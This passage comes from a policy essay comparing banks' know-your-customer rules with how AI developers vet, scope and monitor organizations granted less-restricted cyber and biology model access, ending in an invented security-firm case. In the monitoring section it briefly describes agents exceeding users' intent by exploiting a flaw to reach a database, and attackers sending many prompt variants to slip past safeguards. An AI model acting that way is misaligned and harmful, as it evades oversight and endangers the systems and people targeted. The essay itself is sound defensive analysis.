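The hospital's permission is the strongest item because it comes from the party that misuse would harm. It also sets limits, since the developer can end access when the permission expires. Certifications and past work show that the testers know how to avoid crashing the system by accident, but they don't show good intent, and skill makes an attacker more dangerous.

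The security check deals with a risk that has little to do with the applicant's character. Criminals who steal an honest firm's password get all the access the developer approved for that firm. An outside audit is better evidence of security than the firm's own assurance, though a two-person firm may not be able to afford one.

In biology, the closest equivalent to the hospital's permission is approval from the applicant's institution. A chart of possible requirements from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) includes review of certain risky experiments by an institutional biosafety and biosecurity committee, a plan to reduce the risks, and training for people who handle especially dangerous pathogens. OpenAI considers biosafety and security controls before granting access through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. Its *Trusted access for biology research* also requires proof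 that the applicant has authority to act for the organization.

A committee's approval is good evidence only for the project it reviewed. If the committee approved work on a weakened virus, the laboratory shouldn't use that approval to ask a model about a dangerous one. Some committees may also have little experience with projects done entirely on a computer.

### Newcomers and borrowed credentials

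These requirements favor established organizations, as the developers' current requirements do. Five of the ten academic AI programs that Lavinda examined accepted only certain types of institution. This is a serious drawback because many good security researchers work alone, and it is the main reason to offer more than one way to qualify.

One option is sponsorship, in which an approved member vouches for a newcomer and risks losing its own access if the newcomer misuses the model. That gives sponsors a reason to be careful, but it may also make them vouch only for people they already know. A few might sell their endorsements, and limiting how many newcomers each member can sponsor would reduce the damage.

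Another is a limited trial. The two testers could get 30 days of access to work on a copy of the hospital's system that holds no patient records, with a cap on how much they use the model. This would let them build a track record without needing one first. A patient attacker can behave well for 30 days, so a successful trial should lead to somewhat wider access rather than full access.

Universities could vouch for their researchers by confirming that they work there and that someone supervises the project. This would suit the parasite researcher if her university answers. Lavinda describes asking a US university whether researchers could use a 25-seat AI workspace that a developer had awarded them. The university's policy required a review even for free tools. Its system created a ticket, but 18 days later nobody had given a substantive reply. This is only one case, but a developer that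 relies on institutions to vouch for applicants should give them another route when an institution doesn't reply.

Applicants can also forge credentials or borrow them. Language models make it easy to produce a convincing website or test report, which is one more reason to check credentials with the issuer. Borrowing is harder to spot because the certificate is genuine. A firm might list a certified tester who left last year or who lets the firm use their name for a fee. The developer can ask each listed tester to confirm their role and use the model through their own account, though a tester could still share their password.

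### Which checks to use, and for whom

No law requires AI developers to carry out most of these checks, so they can choose where each is worth the effort. "Higher tiers" here means access for tasks such as writing exploits or designing risky biological experiments.

| Check | Verdict | Who should face it |
|---|---|---|
| Source of wealth | Drop as a routine check | Owners who may be standing in for someone else |
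| Source of funds, beyond identifying the payer | Drop as a routine check | Applicants whose funding is unclear |
| Payer's identity and an account in the applicant's name | Keep | All paying applicants, with an exception for a proven connection |
| Ownership and control | Keep | All organizations, with deeper checks for higher tiers |
| Funder's influence over the work | Keep | Higher tiers |
| Sanctions | Keep, as the law requires | All applicants and their owners |
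| Track record and professional standing | Use instead of wealth | Higher tiers, with sponsorship or a trial as an alternative |
| Written permission to test | Use instead of wealth | Anyone who wants to attack a system that belongs to someone else |
| Biosafety approval | Use instead of wealth | Laboratories planning risky experiments |
| Security of the applicant's systems | Add | All organizations, with outside evidence for higher tiers |

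The Rotterdam company could still pass all of these checks if it hired skilled testers, found real clients and chose a nominee rich enough to be believable. The developer would then have to catch the company by monitoring how it uses the model.

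## Whether approval, purpose and monitoring measures carry over to AI access

The Rotterdam company has skilled testers, real clients and a believable owner, so the developer has to rely on how it approves the company, what it lets the company do and how closely it monitors it. Banks have a measure for each, although FATF makes only closer monitoring compulsory for every high-risk customer. All three are worth adapting for AI access.

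### Who can refuse a paying customer

The bank rule concerns the bank's own decision, so its counterpart is a senior person at the developer accepting the risk. OpenAI's form has the applicant state that it has all its internal approvals, which amounts to the applicant approving its own application. Similarly, the deputy energy minister's signature on her account form would not count as approval by the bank's senior management.

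The applicant's approval is still useful because it makes it harder for a keen tester to commit a firm to a large liability without its directors' knowledge. Anthropic wants the name and title of the company officer who signs off on work for clients for the same reason. Neither signature would stop a front company, because its director would be willing to sign either form.

Neither developer publishes who on its staff approves access. An organization that wants Daybreak Red, OpenAI's higher tier, starts by contacting its OpenAI account representative, whose position is much like that of a relationship manager at a private bank. OpenAI can refuse a customer, but outsiders can't tell who at the company would refuse one worth millions of dollars a year.

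A good candidate to approve access for high-risk customers is the head of the team that investigates misuse, provided that person's pay doesn't depend on sales and only a committee with no stake in the revenue can overrule them. The account representative should supply facts and have no vote. A small developer may have nobody suitable, because its chief executive answers for both safety and revenue. It could pay an outside reviewer for a written opinion.

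Toh and Jain would go further and have independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, govern access. That would remove the conflict of interest, but the institutes would need enough staff to keep up with applications. For comparison, Anthropic aims to decide on applications for its lowest tier within two days.

Senior managers at the developer couldn't read every file either. If 3,000 organizations applied for a lower tier each month and each file took 15 minutes, reading them all would take five managers working full-time. For that tier, a senior manager could instead approve the criteria and read a sample of decisions. Personal approval makes more sense for the higher tiers, which should attract fewer applicants and carry more risk.

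*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, raises the question of what recourse people have if a developer turns them down. At Anthropic, they can apply again after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. This helps an honest firm that sent the wrong certificate, but it also lets a dishonest one learn by trial and error which evidence is accepted. The next reviewer should therefore see the earlier application and the reasons for refusing it.

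### A purpose narrow enough to check

Developers already ask what an applicant wants the model for, and they should keep asking. Narrow answers help more than broad ones. Almost any request would fit "defensive security work", but if the approved use is to test one hospital's patient portal in March, a request about a bank's website, or about the same portal in June, doesn't fit. The developer can then ask for an explanation, as a bank can when a furniture importer pays a boat dealer.

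A developer can also set up access partly around the customer's intended use. By default, OpenAI accepts API requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from internet addresses the customer listed. It advises new members to start with one narrow task and to name the person who will run it and the person who will review it.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) discusses similar controls for outside experts who test models before release, including temporary accounts that expire automatically and access limited to what each person's role requires. Both would suit a security firm whose contract ends on a known date. Charnock and colleagues also warn that such safeguards take staff time, which a developer may not have.

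Comparing conduct with the approved purpose doesn't reveal misuse when the approved work and the misuse look the same. Suppose the hospital's portal runs on widely used software, and a tester asks the model to write an exploit for it. An attacker with the same approval would make the same request, and the exploit would work on any other hospital that uses the software and hasn't fixed the flaw. The developer would see only a request that fits the approved purpose. A bank would at least see who received the money, but the attack might happen on computers the developer can't see.

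The comparison is even harder in biology, because a vaccine researcher and someone who wants to defeat a vaccine might both ask how a virus escapes immunity, and there is nothing like a hospital address to check the question against.

Asking about purpose can therefore catch an approved user who goes beyond the agreed work, but not one who misuses the agreed work, so a good purpose shouldn't excuse an applicant from the other checks. Toh and Jain apply a similar rule when classifying AI systems: a declared purpose can't lower the tier a system is given based on its capability.

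Anthropic also requires applicants for its top tier to detail what they can't do with the tier below. This is a good question because if the lower tier meets the applicant's needs, the developer can refuse the higher one without having to decide whether the applicant is honest.

### What a developer can see

Monitoring carries over best of the three, because a developer can see much more than a bank:

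| | Bank | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| What each record contains | Amount, date, the two parties and perhaps a short reference | The whole request and the model's answer |
| Evidence of purpose | Mostly the pattern of payments | Often the request itself |
| Other people involved | The payer or payee, by name | Only those the user mentions |
| What happens next | Later payments through the same bank | Usually nothing, unless the model does the work itself |
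| How to intervene | Hold the payment | Block the answer or suspend the user |

The developer's view is still incomplete, since users can leave out the name of their target or lie about having permission. The records are more informative when a model works as an agent, connecting to other systems and running commands, because they may then show the attack itself.

Monitoring AI access also has to catch agents that go beyond what their users intended, a problem that doesn't arise at a bank. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that an agent may, for instance, exploit a flaw to get into an internal database. A developer should therefore monitor even the members it trusts completely.

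A single request is often not enough to judge by. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will get past the safeguards. Pogorelec mentions an operation against roughly 50 organizations in which an agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes requests that look like ordinary research until someone reads them together. Software needs a record covering days or weeks to find such patterns.

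### Prompts that the developer may not read

That record may be extremely sensitive. A penetration tester's prompts could list all the unfixed flaws in a client's network, which an attacker would want. Hospitals and law firms also have duties of confidentiality. Many businesses therefore buy AI under zero data retention contracts, which bar the developer from keeping prompts or answers after processing a request.

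Developers changed their position on these contracts several times in 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, an early application form, excluded organizations that had them. In June, Anthropic began keeping prompts and outputs from its strongest models for 30 days, even for customers with such contracts. Its staff couldn't read this data by default, but a small group of approved reviewers could open flagged conversations, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did.

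In August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that would look for patterns without showing prompts to its staff. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's rule requiring data logs. Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, 13 days later, and it reached public beta in November.

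In both systems, the customer can keep the records in storage it controls, and software reads them and raises alerts. The systems differ in who acts on the alerts. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI sees the category and severity of an alert and uses them to decide whether to act. In Anthropic's system, according to *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, alerts go directly to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to review them.

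Anthropic's arrangement works well if someone has stolen an honest company's password, but it would work badly for the Rotterdam company, whose managers would receive alerts about their own attacks and could learn which requests to avoid. A developer that gives anyone elevated access on these terms should get the alerts too.

OpenAI's arrangement has a different weakness. An alert for "exploit development, high severity" describes an approved tester's routine work. Without the prompt, OpenAI's staff can't tell whether the exploit was for the hospital's portal or for someone else's. A developer could solve this by giving the software a list of the systems and dates the developer has approved, so that an alert would also show whether the work was outside them. If it was, the customer could share the relevant prompts or lose access until it did. OpenAI already lets customers share content when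 they appeal a decision.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* presents the change as a response to complaints. A safety condition that changes when large customers object should cause some concern, given how Barclays behaved when it didn't want to irritate its clients. But the new system still looks for patterns across many sessions, and some customers are under strict rules about who may see their information. The main loss is the outside reviewer, because Anthropic considers human review useful for confirming misuse and clearing false alarms, and a dishonest customer will do neither properly.

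### Clouds, resellers and shared accounts

Many organizations use AI through a cloud company such as Amazon, or through a coding tool built on someone else's model, rather than buying it from the developer. The developer can still decide who gets elevated access. Customers who use Daybreak through Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, need OpenAI's approval. According to Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards*, users of Cursor, a coding tool, apply to Anthropic for its program, and Cursor takes on none of the program's obligations.

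The developer may have less control over monitoring. On Bedrock, and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company processes customers' data, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. Pogorelec reports that the cloud company also operates the new safeguards there. Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of alerts, which Anthropic's cyber program requires by default. For now, Anthropic therefore admits Bedrock customers only if they are exempt from data retention, which oddly limits this route to customers whose prompts Anthropic has already agreed not to keep.

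An attacker could split work between a cloud service such as Bedrock and the developer's own service, and neither company would see the whole pattern. Banks have a similar problem with pooled accounts, and UK law now requires customers to tell the bank, on request, whose money is in them. A developer's contract with a cloud company could likewise require the cloud company to pass on serious alerts about approved organizations within a day.

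People also steal or share logins. Anthropic has seen misuse through credentials stolen from its business customers, and it finds this misuse hard to detect without monitoring. In its higher tiers, an organization may add only members of the team named in its application, and they must use a phishing-resistant login method. If the organization exceeds its seat limit, all its users lose the elevated access until it is back within the limit.

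A tester could still lend a colleague a logged-in laptop. The developer might notice this from the records, because an account active for 22 hours a day is probably used by more than one person or by an undisclosed automated agent.

### Review when a new model comes out

EU banks will have to update their files on high-risk customers at least once a year, because a customer's owners or business may change. With AI access, the model changes too, and a better model can make an organization much more dangerous even if it hasn't hired anyone or altered its work.

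OpenAI already makes a new access decision for some releases, so GPT-6 Cyber needs its own approval. Members of Daybreak Blue get looser safeguards on GPT-6 Sol but the standard ones on GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol. By contrast, Anthropic said in October that each tier covers its current models "and new models moving forward".

A review at each model release would happen when the risk changes, and applicants would have a reason to cooperate because they want the new model. Barclays sent WealthTek a questionnaire about an account that was already open, so it had no such leverage, and it waited eight months for a partial reply.

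On the other hand, developers release models often. Anthropic's program covered Claude Mythos 5.1 in October and Mythos 5.2 by early December. If a developer had 1,000 approved organizations, released six models a year and spent three hours reviewing each organization at every release, it would need ten full-time reviewers for this alone. The reviewers would be under pressure to finish quickly, because defenders would be waiting for the model. They could also miss a change of ownership that happened the month after a release.

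Developers should therefore keep the annual review and, at each release, decide once for the whole tier whether the new model can do something dangerous that they didn't consider when they approved people for the old one. If it can, each member applies again for that model. Until developers have decided, members can use the new model with its ordinary safeguards. A sale of the company or a serious alert should prompt a review whatever the date.

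### What supports a bank

When the law requires a bank to ask awkward questions, the bank can tell an offended customer that they are compulsory, and its competitors have to ask them too. But a developer that demands more than its rivals may lose business. The dispute over stored prompts looks like an example, since Anthropic changed its rule within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. However, Anthropic had designed the replacement with more than 100 customers, so it must have started before the announcement.

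Bank supervisors also read customer files and fine banks for bad ones. RUSI describes AI access standards as fragmented and set ad hoc by developers. Under EU law, the European Commission's AI Office can demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them, but that is different from checking whether a developer approved the right customers. The US government's part in reviewing Anthropic's top-tier applications is closer to such a check.

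An AI developer can look up a firm's directors in a public register as easily as a bank can. But no register lists everyone who is allowed to attack a computer system, in the way the UK's financial register lists the firms allowed to hold client money. Developers rely instead on industry accreditations and on permission from the system's owner.

Reporting is probably the biggest gap. Under FATF's Recommendation 21, countries should protect banks from liability for breaching confidentiality when they report a suspicion in good faith. A developer that tells the police about a customer's prompts may have to work out for itself whether its contract and privacy law allow this. Child sexual abuse material is an exception. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent cases, so the company keeps flagged images for manual review even under a zero data retention contract. Legislators could create a similar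 duty for serious cyber or biological misuse, but they would have to define it carefully, because a security tester's normal work can look like a crime.

Developers have some advantages over banks. Suspending a customer's access usually doesn't leave them unable to pay rent, and a refused applicant can still use the public models.

Bank rules do not bind AI developers. If someone harmed by a misused model sued the developer for negligence, a court could at most treat those rules as evidence of what reasonable care involves. They would probably be weak evidence, because legislators wrote them to keep criminal money out of banks. The practices of other AI developers would be more relevant.

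### A security company with 40 employees

Brannock Security, an invented company in Bristol, has 40 employees. On 11 January 2027 it asks an AI developer for a less restricted model that can write exploits. It wants to use the model to test the systems of two hospitals and a water company.

| Measure | Evidence requested | What the developer finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, ownership and sanctions | Registration details; list of owners; agreement with any investor | The founder owns 70% and a British investment fund owns 30%; the fund doesn't see test results; no owner is on a sanctions list | Pass |
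| Source of funds and source of wealth | Only the payer's identity | Brannock pays from its own account, and nobody appears to be standing in for the founder | No further questions |
| Competence and security | Accreditation; testers' certificates; an outside security audit | All are genuine, but one of the 12 listed testers left in November | Pass for 11 testers |
| Applicant's internal approval | Name of the director who accepted the terms | The chief executive hadn't heard about the indemnity; she reads the terms and signs | Pass |
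| Purpose | Systems, dates and each client's written permission | Both hospitals gave permission; the water company's letter came from a maintenance contractor | Accept the hospitals, refuse the water company |
| Monitoring | Where Brannock will store prompts and who will handle alerts | Its contracts with the hospitals don't let outsiders read its findings | Storage under Brannock's control, with alerts to both companies |
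| Developer's own approval | A reviewer's written opinion | The reviewer recommends acceptance for the hospitals only | The head of the misuse team accepts, with conditions |

Brannock first described its purpose as "offensive security services". The developer sent this back because any attack would have fitted it. The second version named the two hospitals' patient portals, with permission to test one until 31 March and the other until 30 June. The account representative argued for including the water company, which was Brannock's largest client. The head of the misuse team refused, because the contractor had no authority over the water company's systems, and recorded that reason in the file.

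Access begins on 1 February, under these conditions:

- only the 11 testers may use the model, each with their own login, and only through the developer's own service;
- access for each hospital's portal ends on the day that hospital's permission expires;
- clients receive finished reports and can't prompt the model themselves;
- Brannock keeps all prompts and answers for a year, in storage set so that nobody can delete them early;
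- the monitoring software has the list of approved systems and dates, and the developer sees each alert's category and severity and whether the work was outside the list;
- after a serious alert, Brannock shows the developer the relevant prompts within one working day or loses access;
- Brannock reports a tester's departure the same day, and any change of owner within a week.

The developer asks Brannock to keep the records for a year instead of 30 days, because an exploit may turn up in an attack months after someone wrote it. Before agreeing, Brannock gets the hospitals' consent to store the records and to show prompts after a serious alert.

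On 1 March, the developer will check how Brannock is using the model, and it will carry out a full review by 1 February 2028. It will bring the full review forward if Brannock changes owner or causes a serious alert. If the developer releases a stronger model, Brannock will get it with ordinary safeguards until the developer has decided what the tier should cover. Brannock can add another hospital by sending that hospital's permission, without starting again.

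In mid-March the software reports work outside the approved list. The developer suspends the tester involved and asks for the prompts. They show that the first hospital's portal sends appointment reminders through another company's server, and that the tester had followed the connection without noticing. The developer restores his access the next day and tells Brannock to leave that server alone until its owner gives permission.

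The same software would raise no alert if the tester wrote an exploit for the hospital's portal, as agreed, and then sold a copy. The developer might find out only after someone used the copy to attack another hospital. The stored prompts would help investigators identify the tester but would not have prevented the attack.
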